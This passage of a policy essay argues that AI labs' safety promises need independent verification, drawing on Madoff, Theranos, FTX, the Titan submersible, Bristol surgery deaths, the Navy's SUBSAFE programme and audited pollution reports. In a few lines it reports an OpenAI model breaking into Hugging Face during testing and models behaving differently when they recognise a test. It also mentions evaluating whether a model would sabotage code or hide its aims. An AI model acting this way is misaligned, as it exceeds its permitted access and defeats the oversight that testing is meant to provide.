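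By September, Amodei was having a private dinner with Trump, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development*. He then signed the accord. Michael is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines with Anthropic. Relations had improved greatly in seven months, but Congress had passed no law on the uses that caused the dispute.

Amodei's refusal is good evidence that he meant his restrictions, because he risked government business and a fight with the Pentagon to keep them. But the refusal protected the public only from misuse of Claude, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and would still apply if Amodei left. The dispute also gives labs a reason to be careful about criticising the government, which is both their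 customer and their potential regulator.

### Whom the public trusts

Polls suggest that most Americans would not accept a founder's word on safety. In a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. A broader Pew Research Center survey, published in April 2025, found that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, the figures were 55% and 53%.

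People who distrust both companies and government may prefer that someone else check AI systems. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% said that independent experts should test them for safety. These polls predate the alarms of 2026, and their questions were about companies or executives in general, not particular founders. Someone can distrust the industry and still admire Altman or Amodei. Even so, the polls give little support to the idea that famous leaders can reassure the public by themselves.

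### Why officials still rely on lab leaders

Trump gave one explanation at the White House, saying that AI models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. Few officials could judge whether a model is hiding its aims, and governments struggle to hire people who could earn far more at a lab.

Technical complexity only partly explains why governments rely on founders' promises. To find out whether a lab ran a promised test, hired an auditor or reported a break-in, an official needs access to its records and the legal right to demand them, but no training in machine learning. Duball recounts that The New York Times found emails suggesting OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident. An inspector with the right to see such emails could have asked about them before the break-in.

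Congress could create that right but has not agreed on how. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report. Technology does outpace detailed rules, but a duty to keep test records and show them to an inspector would not go out of date with each new model. Where the government could have imposed such a duty but asked for a founder's promise instead, it was relying on trust rather than evidence.

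Officials would still need testimony from people at the labs, because only those people have built and tested the most powerful models. Legislators who refused to hear them would write worse rules. Even independent experts have ties to the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53 and later served for a time as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave out much of the relevant knowledge.

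Testimony is most useful on questions that other witnesses can answer too. Russell and Bengio testified alongside Amodei when he warned about biological weapons, and any biologist could examine the claim later. But no one outside OpenAI could contradict Altman when he said the company tested its models thoroughly. A senator at the 2023 hearing could have asked him to name the auditors, then invited them to testify with the records in front of them.

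## Madoff, Theranos and FTX

Investors have lost billions of dollars by skipping checks that take little more effort than asking to see an auditor's records. Bernard Madoff, Elizabeth Holmes and Sam Bankman-Fried each raised huge sums from people who trusted them. Madoff pleaded guilty to fraud, and juries convicted the other two. In all three cases, somebody with access could have exposed the problem earlier by getting evidence that the founder did not control.

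### Madoff's missing trades

Madoff started his Wall Street firm in 1960 with $5,000 of savings and made it one of the largest dealers in its market, according to *The Madoff Case*. He chaired the NASDAQ stock exchange and sat on committees that advised the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He also ran a Ponzi scheme. He took money from private clients, supposedly to buy shares, with options to limit the losses, and used it to pay other clients' withdrawals.

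Many investment managers leave their clients' shares with an independent bank, which can confirm that the shares exist. Madoff's firm kept custody itself, so his clients had only the statements it printed. Its auditor was a suburban practice with one active accountant.

Harry Markopolos began studying Madoff about a decade before the collapse, when his supervisor at a Boston investment firm gave him the task (Boston College's *Googled*, 2009). He told Congress that he needed four hours to see through the scheme (The Washington Times, 2009). One of the strongest arguments against Madoff, which required no inside information, was that his strategy needed more options than the exchanges traded. If he was buying them privately, other firms must have been selling him enormous quantities, but nobody could find a firm that was.

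Markopolos sent versions of his analysis to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, the SEC's inspector general (Kotz, 2009) counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. The agency responded with two investigations and three examinations but never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

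The SEC came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, the clearing house that tracks who owns US shares, but got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for trading data but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. Another team wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades. The institution replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, and the manager who received the reply did not follow up.

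In 2006 Madoff gave the SEC his account number at DTC, the clearing house. He recalled thinking, "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over," but the SEC never called, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

Kotz blamed inexperienced teams, poor planning and a narrow focus. The examiners were mostly looking for front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. In a follow-up review, the SEC (2009) added that the examiners had not understood how Madoff's supposed trades were executed and settled. Two SEC offices examined him at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of them.

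It is harder to say how much Madoff's reputation contributed to the SEC's failure. Markopolos accused the agency of incompetence and "an unwillingness to take on a big player". Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had interfered or that anyone's personal ties had influenced the work, so incompetence alone explains much of the failure. But the staff repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions and accepted his explanations, and they might have been less patient with someone less well known.

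### Theranos and its demonstrations

Holmes left college in her second year and founded Theranos in 2003. She said its machine could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Theranos raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015, according to the SEC's (2018) complaint against the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. Yet its own devices performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered. It ran the others on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified, or sent them to outside laboratories.

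Holmes had an impressive board that included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry and the general James Mattis. They knew a lot about government but very little about blood testing. They also had little power over her because, according to the SEC's (2018) complaint, her special shares gave her almost complete voting control.

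Investors did look at the technology, but Theranos controlled what they saw. Potential investors met Holmes, saw the machines and gave some blood from a finger. Theranos then often tested the blood on another manufacturer's equipment without telling them. When some investors tried the service at a pharmacy with a doctor's order, Holmes had employees remove any tests from the order that Theranos couldn't do with a finger prick.

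To verify that Theranos's own device worked, an investor needed a technician to stay with the sample while the device processed it. Sending a second sample to an ordinary laboratory would not have been enough, because Theranos might well have produced a matching result on a commercial machine. Audited accounts would also have helped. Balwani projected revenue of more than $100 million for 2014, but the company recorded little more than $100,000. Holmes and Balwani also falsely told investors that the US military had deployed the technology in Afghanistan. Three military contracts had brought in only about $300,000 in total.

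Two young laboratory employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, a grandson of the director, raised concerns inside the company and with regulators. In October 2015, *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that Theranos was using competitors' machines (Fortune, 2018). Federal inspectors examined its California laboratory that autumn and concluded that some practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos later retracted two years of test results, and regulators barred Holmes for two years from running a laboratory (News Sniffer, *Theranos and its founder Elizabeth Holmes charged with 'massive fraud'*).

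A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld her 135-month sentence, Balwani's 155-month sentence, and an order to repay $452 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Ninth Circuit affirms Elizabeth Holmes conviction in $452M Theranos fraud case* (2025).

### FTX and its missing board

Bankman-Fried opened the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. He said he was getting rich to give the money away, as some effective altruists recommend, and journalists often described his cheap car and scruffy clothes. In January 2022 investors valued the company at $32 billion. People still saw it as the "golden child of cryptocurrency" at the start of November, according to Fortune (2022).

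Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's co-founder, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that secretly used FTX customers' money. FTX normally sold a trader's holdings automatically when losses grew too large, but exempted Alameda from parts of this system. John Ray, who had overseen the energy company Enron after its collapse, took over FTX on 11 November 2022. Six days later, he told the court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

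Many FTX companies had never held a board meeting. Supervisors approved payments with emojis in an online chat, and Bankman-Fried encouraged staff to use messaging apps that deleted conversations. Alameda's accounts listed a $1 billion loan to Bankman-Fried. Ray found audit opinions for two of the four groups of companies but advised the court not to rely on them. He could not find audited accounts for Alameda.

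A useful check would have compared what FTX owed its customers with the coins it held. Its balance sheet did not allow this comparison because the liabilities excluded the cryptocurrency that customers had deposited. As a result, the main exchange group reported liabilities of only $466 million in September 2022. A business that only stores other people's coins may have grounds to leave them out, but then somebody has to confirm that the coins are there.

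No outside investor had much reason to pay for this, because about 600 investors shared a quarter of FTX's main company and, according to Ray, none owned more than 2%. In the end, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet on 2 November 2022. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, then announced that he would sell his holding of FTX's own token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX was bankrupt nine days after the article appeared.

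| | Madoff | Theranos | FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of trust | Standing on Wall Street and steady returns | Press profiles and famous directors | Apparent altruism and respected backers |
| Missing check | Confirm trades with the clearing house | Watch the device test an independent sample | Match customers' deposits to coins held |
| Who raised the alarm | Markopolos and other investment professionals | Employees, then a newspaper | A news site, then a rival |
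| How long it lasted | At least 16 years | About five years from its first pharmacy deal | Three and a half years |
| Loss before recoveries | Roughly $17 billion to $20 billion of clients' deposits | Most of the $700 million raised from 2013 to 2015 | About $8 billion for customers and $1.7 billion for investors |

The $65 billion often given for losses in Madoff's fraud includes profits that never existed. His victims and FTX's customers eventually recovered most of what they had lost, though FTX valued its customers' coins at the low prices of November 2022. FTX's estate raised some of the money by selling a stake in Anthropic for more than $1.3 billion.

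### How one endorsement leads to another

Madoff's clients were reassured that the SEC had found nothing. When potential investors hesitated, he told them the SEC had examined him. Kotz concluded that the examinations had encouraged more people to invest, so a weak check did more harm than having none. The examiners had never tested whether the trades were real, but investors had no way of knowing that.

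At Theranos, press coverage made information from Holmes look independently confirmed. She gave interviews to journalists, who wrote admiring articles, and the company put the articles in the binders it sent to investors. A *Fortune* article in the binders said that Theranos bought no analysers from other companies. An investor who read that and then heard it from Holmes might have thought the claim had two independent sources, when Holmes was probably the source of both.

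Even careful people can fall into this trap. Suppose investors decide in turn whether to back a company that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private impression that is right two times in three, and can see what earlier investors decided but not why. If the first two invest, the third should invest even if her own impression is bad, because their decisions together outweigh it. The same is true of everyone after her. If investors toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, a bad company has a 22% chance of attracting the first two, and if it does, everyone after them invests too. Economists call this an information cascade, and the later investors' decisions add no information about the company, however many of them there are.

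Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, invested $275 million in FTX after about eight months of due diligence, which included reading audited accounts. It later admitted that its faith in Bankman-Fried seemed to have been misplaced, and said it had formed its view of him partly by talking to other people. If those people had also relied on his reputation, consulting more people like them would hardly have helped.

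Secrecy protected all three founders, partly because it can look like a sign of valuable knowledge. An anonymous informant told the SEC in 2005 that Madoff's firm refused "to disclose anything". His admirers could assume he was protecting a brilliant method. Theranos used code names for other companies' machines in its records to hide them even from other employees. Honest companies keep secrets too, so secrecy alone proves little. But confirming Madoff's trades with the clearing house would not have revealed his strategy to a competitor, so he could have had no good commercial reason to object.

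Asking for proof can also feel rude or seem likely to lose the investor a deal. In 2010 the pharmacy chain Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to assess Theranos. Theranos refused both his request to see its laboratory and his proposal to compare its results with a hospital's. Walgreens went ahead with the partnership anyway, partly because its executives feared losing it to their rival CVS.

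Apparent sacrifices made the founders easier to trust. Holmes never sold any of her Theranos shares, and Bankman-Fried had promised to give away most of his fortune. Neither was good evidence of honesty. A founder who holds all her shares has a strong reason to keep their price up, and one who believes his money will save lives may find it easier to excuse how he gets it. Anthropic's founders have made a pledge similar to Bankman-Fried's, and outsiders should be just as cautious about treating it as evidence that the company's safety claims are true.

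### What three failures can prove

Madoff, Theranos and FTX are famous because they failed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often trust in a founder turns out badly. Investors who skip due diligence and succeed are rarely studied as warnings. In 1998, for example, Andy Bechtolsheim wrote a $100,000 cheque to Google after a short demonstration, before the company legally existed, and made a fortune.

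Suppose 70% of start-ups raise money without a serious outside check, and that skipping the check doesn't affect whether they fail. There would still be about a one-in-three chance that three failures picked at random had all skipped it. Writers choose failures that fit the lesson, which makes such a pattern even more likely in their examples.

Madoff's case allows a better comparison because different investors looked at the same business. Kotz found that numerous private firms did basic due diligence on Madoff, without any legal power to demand records, and decided not to invest. They saw the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. This shows that an outsider could have learned enough to stay away, but it doesn't show how reliable such checks are, because Kotz did not count the firms that checked and invested anyway.

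### Chief executives who win awards

Larger samples can show whether fame itself is a problem. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) tracks US companies after their chief executives won awards from national media organisations. Simply comparing results before and after an award would be misleading, because people win awards after unusually good years. Some of that success is luck, so results would probably have fallen back without the award.

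To deal with this, Malmendier and Tate estimated each chief executive's chance of winning an award from personal and company characteristics, then matched each winner with the non-winner whose estimated chance at the time was closest. If a winner and her match both had a 20% chance, for example, luck should fade at about the same rate for both, and any further gap between them would be more likely to come from the award.

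The winners' companies did worse than those of the matched non-winners in share price and operating results. The winners' pay rose, and they spent more time sitting on outside boards and writing books. Their companies were also more likely to manage earnings, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better. The effects were strongest where corporate governance was weak, and companies with strong shareholder rights suffered no decline. Malmendier and Tate concluded that boards should monitor a chief executive more closely after an award.

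Matching can account only for characteristics researchers can observe, and the judges may have favoured people who differed in some other way. Malmendier and Tate also admit that the hope of winning might make many chief executives work harder, which would offset some of the damage. They measured performance and accounting, not safety, which fame could affect differently. Still, people usually ask for less evidence when a founder becomes a celebrity, and these results give outsiders a reason to ask for more.

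### Which lessons apply to AI labs

Unlike Theranos, frontier labs have main products that plainly work, so the comparison is fairer for their safety claims, which users can't easily test, than for their capability claims.

The most useful lesson is to get evidence from a source the company does not control. Theranos could fool visitors because its own staff handled the blood. A lab that runs its own safety tests has a similar opportunity to mislead, even if it never does. For a promise about resources, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team, the company that supplied the computers might be able to partly confirm whether the promise was kept, much as a clearing house could have confirmed whether Madoff's trades took place.

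Outsiders should also ask what each examiner looked at. An evaluator might spend a week testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and never study whether it would sabotage its owner's code. If the lab then tells investors that outside experts tested the model, the investors may assume that the tests covered both risks. Evaluators could prevent this by publishing what they did not examine. Five evaluators who each ran their own tests would be much more reassuring than five who read the same company report.

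Madoff, Theranos and FTX are a poorer guide to honest mistakes than to fraud. Checking for deception would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, for example. Madoff knew that he had made no trades, and a single call to the clearing house could have proved it. A lab leader may sincerely believe that her next model will be safe, and no record can show what it will do next year. An auditor can confirm that her staff ran the tests she described, but those tests may miss the danger.

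Financial frauds also tend to end when people want their money back. Madoff confessed in December 2008, during the financial crisis, because he could not meet his clients' withdrawals, and FTX collapsed within days once its customers lost confidence. Users can abandon an AI model just as quickly, but their leaving would not reveal a hidden flaw. The flaw could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm, which selling the company's assets in bankruptcy could not undo.

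## The Titan submersible, Bristol heart surgery and the US Navy's submarines

Madoff knew that his trades did not exist, but Stockton Rush seems to have believed his submersible was safe. He was piloting the Titan when it imploded near the wreck of the Titanic on 18 June 2023, killing him and four others. To guard against an honest mistake like his, outsiders need evidence that would justify overruling the leader, and somebody with the power to do it.

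### Rush and the Titan

Rush ran OceanGate, a Washington State company he had co-founded. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. The Titan's passengers sat in a carbon-fibre cylinder glued between titanium ends, a design that had almost never been used in the deep ocean.

Owners of submersibles can ask a classification society, an independent engineering body, to check the design, construction and testing against its standards. No society classed the Titan. OceanGate's *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019) argued that approving a new design could take years and that educating outsiders about every innovation was "anathema to rapid innovation". It also pointed out that operator error causes most accidents and that classification does not cover how a crew operates a vessel. OceanGate relied instead on sensors that measured strain in the hull and detected the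 sound of cracking. It said their warnings would give the crew time to surface.

OceanGate was right that a classed vessel can have a careless crew, but that is a reason to check both the vessel and the crew. OceanGate also offered only its own word for its claim about the sensors. The listening system did not give enough warning on the last dive, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, found that OceanGate had never shown that it would.

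Experts had offered Rush a way to innovate and still have an outside check. In March 2018, more than 20 submersible professionals backed a letter warning him that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The letter, which the US Coast Guard published under the name of the Marine Technology Society (2018), accepted performance tests as a valid way to prove a new technology and asked only that a classification society review and witness them. The Marine Technology Society never formally sent the letter, but Rush received a draft and discussed it with the chair of the society's submersible committee. They "agreed to disagree", according to the society's *Message From MTS Leadership* (2023). Rush didn't have to act on the warning because nobody who had backed the letter had any power over him.

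People inside OceanGate also objected. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan in January 2018 and listed 26 components that needed attention. He asked for more tests of the hull, and OceanGate fired him five days after he submitted his report. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), he complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and the agency never began its investigation. He gave up that December. Whistleblower laws for AI labs will not help much if nobody has time to investigate complaints.

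The director of engineering had more success for a while, because Rush wanted his approval before taking customers to the Titanic. In spring 2019 he refused, since the hull was flexing too much and the sensor readings worried him. Rush scheduled more test dives, and in May a pilot found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate cancelled the expedition, publicly blamed problems with its support ship, and fired the engineer in July. It retired the hull only after tests in a pressure chamber showed the hull could no longer reach the Titanic safely.

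OceanGate then built a second carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang as the Titan surfaced, and the strain readings changed afterwards. OceanGate did not act on the readings, which the Coast Guard concluded were signs of serious structural damage. A later director of engineering left in early 2023 because he thought the company was compromising safety too much. An earlier director had stopped the 2019 expedition, but Rush kept the position empty for the 2023 season.

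OceanGate's written rules gave people other than Rush authority over safety. Its manual described a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the post. Several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer. A mission director could cancel a dive but reported to Rush. On a dive in July 2021, the mission director repeatedly gave instructions to release a faulty tray of weights so the Titan could surface. Rush objected because there was no spare tray, and proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours.

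Passengers may have taken comfort from the Titan's record, which OceanGate inflated by including 49 dives made with the scrapped hull. The new hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried passengers to the Titanic. By the Canadian board's count, it then reached the seabed near the wreck 14 times in 2021 and 2022. If every dive had carried the same risk, 14 safe dives would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the risk was below about 19% per dive. But each dive damaged the hull, so the risk was probably rising and the earlier safe dives were even weaker evidence that the next would be safe. The board's laboratory calculated that if the whole hull was as weak as the weakest sample, it could have used up more than 82% of its fatigue life before the last dive.

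Rush risked his life by diving in the Titan. This was strong evidence that he trusted the hull but weak evidence that the hull was strong, because he had little reliable data about its strength. A leader who sincerely believes that a product is safe can also hide evidence that would lead others to doubt it, and Rush was less candid about bad news than his courage might suggest. A former trainee pilot told investigators that OceanGate had instructed employees to keep the crack in the first hull secret.

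US and Canadian investigators put much of the blame on engineering. The Coast Guard cited poor design and testing, failure to analyse how long the hull would last, and the threat of dismissal that kept staff quiet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also faulted OceanGate's engineering process. The Canadian board added that the company's view of risk largely reflected Rush's own.

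According to the Coast Guard, OceanGate's reputation helped it avoid scrutiny, as did intimidation and legal allowances for scientific work. The company advertised its links with Boeing, the University of Washington and NASA. But Boeing had left the project after a preliminary study, the university's laboratory had withdrawn in a dispute over safety, and NASA had only given advice. Outsiders who saw those names could easily have assumed that somebody had approved the hull.

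### What the death rates showed at Bristol

In the early 1990s James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana operated on children's hearts at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. Wisheart was the senior surgeon and in 1992 became medical director of the trust that ran the hospital, so a doctor with concerns about heart surgery would normally have had to report them to him.

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, thought too many babies were dying. He wrote to the chief executive in 1990 and later collected figures with a colleague, Andrew Black. According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Concerns 1993*, their results were ready by early 1993. The numbers were small but suggested that Bristol might be doing significantly worse than the national average.

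The surgeons could have seen the warning signs themselves. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Statistics Relating to the Clinical Performance of Paediatric Cardiac Surgical Services* describes the logs, annual reports and returns to a national register that Bristol's doctors already produced. But nobody had a clear duty to compare the figures with those of other hospitals and act on them. According to a later official summary, published by the Thirlwall Inquiry, there was confusion at national level about who was responsible for monitoring the quality of care.

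The small number of operations also made it easy to blame bad luck. Suppose 12% of babies die after a certain operation, and a surgeon of average skill performs it 20 times. There is about an 8% chance that five or more of his patients will die, a death rate of at least 25%. Among 12 such surgeons, the chance that at least one will have a death rate that high is about 65%. Over 100 operations, however, an average surgeon would reach a 25% death rate less than once in 3,000 times. Bolsin and Black's figures were a good reason to investigate, even if they could not prove that the surgeons were at fault.

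In January 1995 Dhasmana planned a complex operation on an 18-month-old boy, Joshua Loveday. Bolsin objected at a meeting the evening before, but his colleagues decided to go ahead, and Joshua died. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, later examined 53 operations by the two surgeons; 29 of the children had died. In 1998 it found both surgeons and the chief executive, also a doctor, guilty of serious professional misconduct.

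*Learning from Bristol* (2001), the report of a public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy, came out three years later. It estimated that 30 to 35 more babies under one year old had died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical English unit. People often call these "excess deaths", but a witness told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), about events at another English hospital, that he regretted using the phrase. About half of all hospitals will have more deaths than expected because the expected number is an average. Bristol's excess was a serious finding because it was far too large to be due to chance.

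The surgeons were not frauds. According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report*, Dhasmana told bereaved parents at the inquiry that he wished he could turn back the clock, and said that some families' support made him feel "still trusted in some corners". Those families may have judged his kindness and effort accurately, but a family sees only one operation, which is not enough to work out a surgeon's death rate.

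### Publishing surgeons' results

British heart surgeons had pooled anonymous figures since 1977. After the Bristol scandal, a national audit began tracking children's heart operations by hospital, and surgeons who operated on adults later published death rates under their own names. A hospital with unusually many deaths now has to explain them, however well regarded its surgeons are.

Paul Aylin and colleagues calculated in the *BMJ* in 2004 that the death rate for babies under one after open-heart surgery at Bristol fell from 29% between 1991 and 1995 to 3% between 1999 and 2002. Across England, the rate fell from 12% to 4%.

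The audit was not the only cause of the improvement. In 1995 Bristol hired a specialist children's heart surgeon and moved the operations to its children's hospital. HSJ's *Bristol heart figures improve on eve of inquiry report* shows that results there were already better before the inquiry made its recommendations. Surgical techniques and intensive care also improved everywhere. The strongest argument for the audit is that it would reveal another hospital with Bristol's problems sooner, but the change in average death rates can't show whether it would.

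Critics of publishing surgical results worry that surgeons will protect their figures by turning away the sickest patients. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that after New York and Pennsylvania published surgeons' death rates, surgeons chose healthier patients and the sicker ones fared worse.

Auditors can reduce this incentive by adjusting for risk. Suppose low-risk patients have a 1% chance of dying and high-risk patients have a 20% chance. A surgeon with 90 low-risk patients and ten high-risk ones should expect 2.9 deaths, and a surgeon with 50 of each should expect 10.5. If four of the first surgeon's patients die and eight of the second's do, the first has a lower death rate but more deaths than expected, while the second has fewer than expected.

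The results in Britain have been more encouraging. Ben Bridgewater and colleagues studied more than 25,000 coronary bypass operations in north-west England and found in 2007 that the death rate had fallen from 2.4% to 1.8%, while surgeons were treating more high-risk patients. Aylin and colleagues also found that the national fall in babies' deaths did not seem to come from surgeons avoiding difficult operations. Some surgeons may still refuse patients whose risks the formula understates, and an audit that counts only operations would miss patients who died without surgery.

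### What the Navy learned from the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy did not know the exact cause, but that a pipe joint had probably failed and the engine room had flooded. In this account, salt water shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine.

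The Navy sent the Thresher to sea despite signs of trouble with its brazed joints. During the submarine's last period in the shipyard, workers used ultrasound to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, but only as far as they could without delaying the ship. About 14% of the tested joints were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints across the submarine.

The Navy also had a widely trusted expert, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its nuclear propulsion programme. He judged the procedure for the Thresher's 1961 deep dive unsafe, had it changed and went along on the trial, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. His judgment may have made that dive safer, but the other joints still needed testing two years later.

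In December 1963 the Navy issued the certification rules for SUBSAFE, a programme covering the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. For work on these parts, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records of the materials, welds, inspections and tests, signed by the people who did the work. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify a submarine without these records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

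Independent reviewers check the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. Auditors also inspect a sample of the installed equipment. Before a new submarine goes on sea trials, a programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a certifying official. The office that sets the technical requirements and the office that audits compliance must both send representatives and agree. Either office can stop the process until its concern is resolved. The Navy carries out another review after the trials, and later repairs to the covered parts need new records.

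Seniority still matters under SUBSAFE, because authorised specialists can approve exceptions to a requirement, but they have to identify the risk and answer for the decision. A manager under pressure to finish on time cannot waive the requirement alone. This makes SUBSAFE a stronger safeguard than letting an organisation certify its own work, as aircraft manufacturers partly do.

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has since lost only one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that the programme would not have prevented that loss.

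Comparing the two periods exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early submarines were primitive. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War, or one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more submarines by 2026, so luck is unlikely to explain why it lost only one. But training, navigation and design also improved, and the Navy retired its older diesel submarines.

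New technology does not fully explain the US Navy's safety record, since the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines between 1970 and 2000. But most of those accidents began with fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE does not cover. A 2005 accident provides more direct evidence. USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor, but the pressure hull held and the submarine surfaced. SUBSAFE has probably saved lives, although nobody can say how many.

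The programme also weakened when things went well. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent office to check compliance more strictly. After equipment failures and the office's audits raised concerns, a senior review found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. Sullivan also described yearly training in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

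### Evidence that can overrule a leader

OceanGate and Bristol both had useful data before people died, so measurement alone was not enough. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, by contrast, stops a submarine when evidence is missing or bad, unless someone with the proper authority approves an exception.

| | Titan | Bristol before 1995 | US Navy under SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people measure? | Strain and cracking sounds in the hull | Deaths after surgery | Materials, welds and test results |
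| Who could stop operations? | Rush, and in 2019 the director of engineering | The surgeons and hospital managers | The certifying official and two independent offices |
| Could seniority override the evidence? | Yes | Yes | Only through a formal exception |

A frontier lab could adopt a similar rule and refuse to release a model when the record of a required safety test is missing, even if its founder or chief scientist is sure the test went well. Someone outside the product team would need the power to enforce the rule, and the chief executive should not be able to leave that person's job vacant, as Rush did.

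The harder problem is deciding which tests to require. Engineers know the pressure at the depth of the Titanic, and hospitals can count deaths, but there is no agreed measure of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Surgeons also perform the same operation many times, while labs release only a few frontier models a year, each different from the last.

Testing a model can also be harder than testing a hull. Engineers can put an empty hull in a pressure chamber, where its failure endangers no one. A model can affect outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's model did when it broke into Hugging Face. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

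Labs therefore have a better excuse than OceanGate for lacking settled standards, but they can still let outsiders review and witness their tests, as the experts asked Rush to do in 2018. Standards can improve with use. The Navy changed its SUBSAFE rules 37 times in the first 11 years, and British surgeons pooled their results long before they had good ways to adjust for risk. An early measure of AI risk would probably be crude, and labs might learn to score well on it without becoming safer. Evaluators would need to keep revising it based on near misses, so that they do not have to wait for a disaster like the loss of the Thresher.

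## When audits do better than reputation, and when they fail

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who examine them, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client to one who reports fewer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters by changing the arrangement for some companies but not others.

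### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for work that should have cost a typical textile plant around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

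The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 under a new system for two years and left the other 240 to hire auditors as usual. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

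Late in the second year, the engineers took readings at a sample of plants in both groups, which made it possible to check whether the auditors' reports were accurate.

| Share of all pollution readings | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

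The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a reading within the limit as a violation, a passing result was correct about 66% of the time under the usual system and 92% under the new one. A regulator learned little from a passing report under the usual system, because 56% of all readings were within the limit anyway.

The false figures also tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the usual system put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without being low enough to attract attention.

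Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. Their honesty depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, so a regulator needed to ask about those conditions rather than whether a particular firm was honest.

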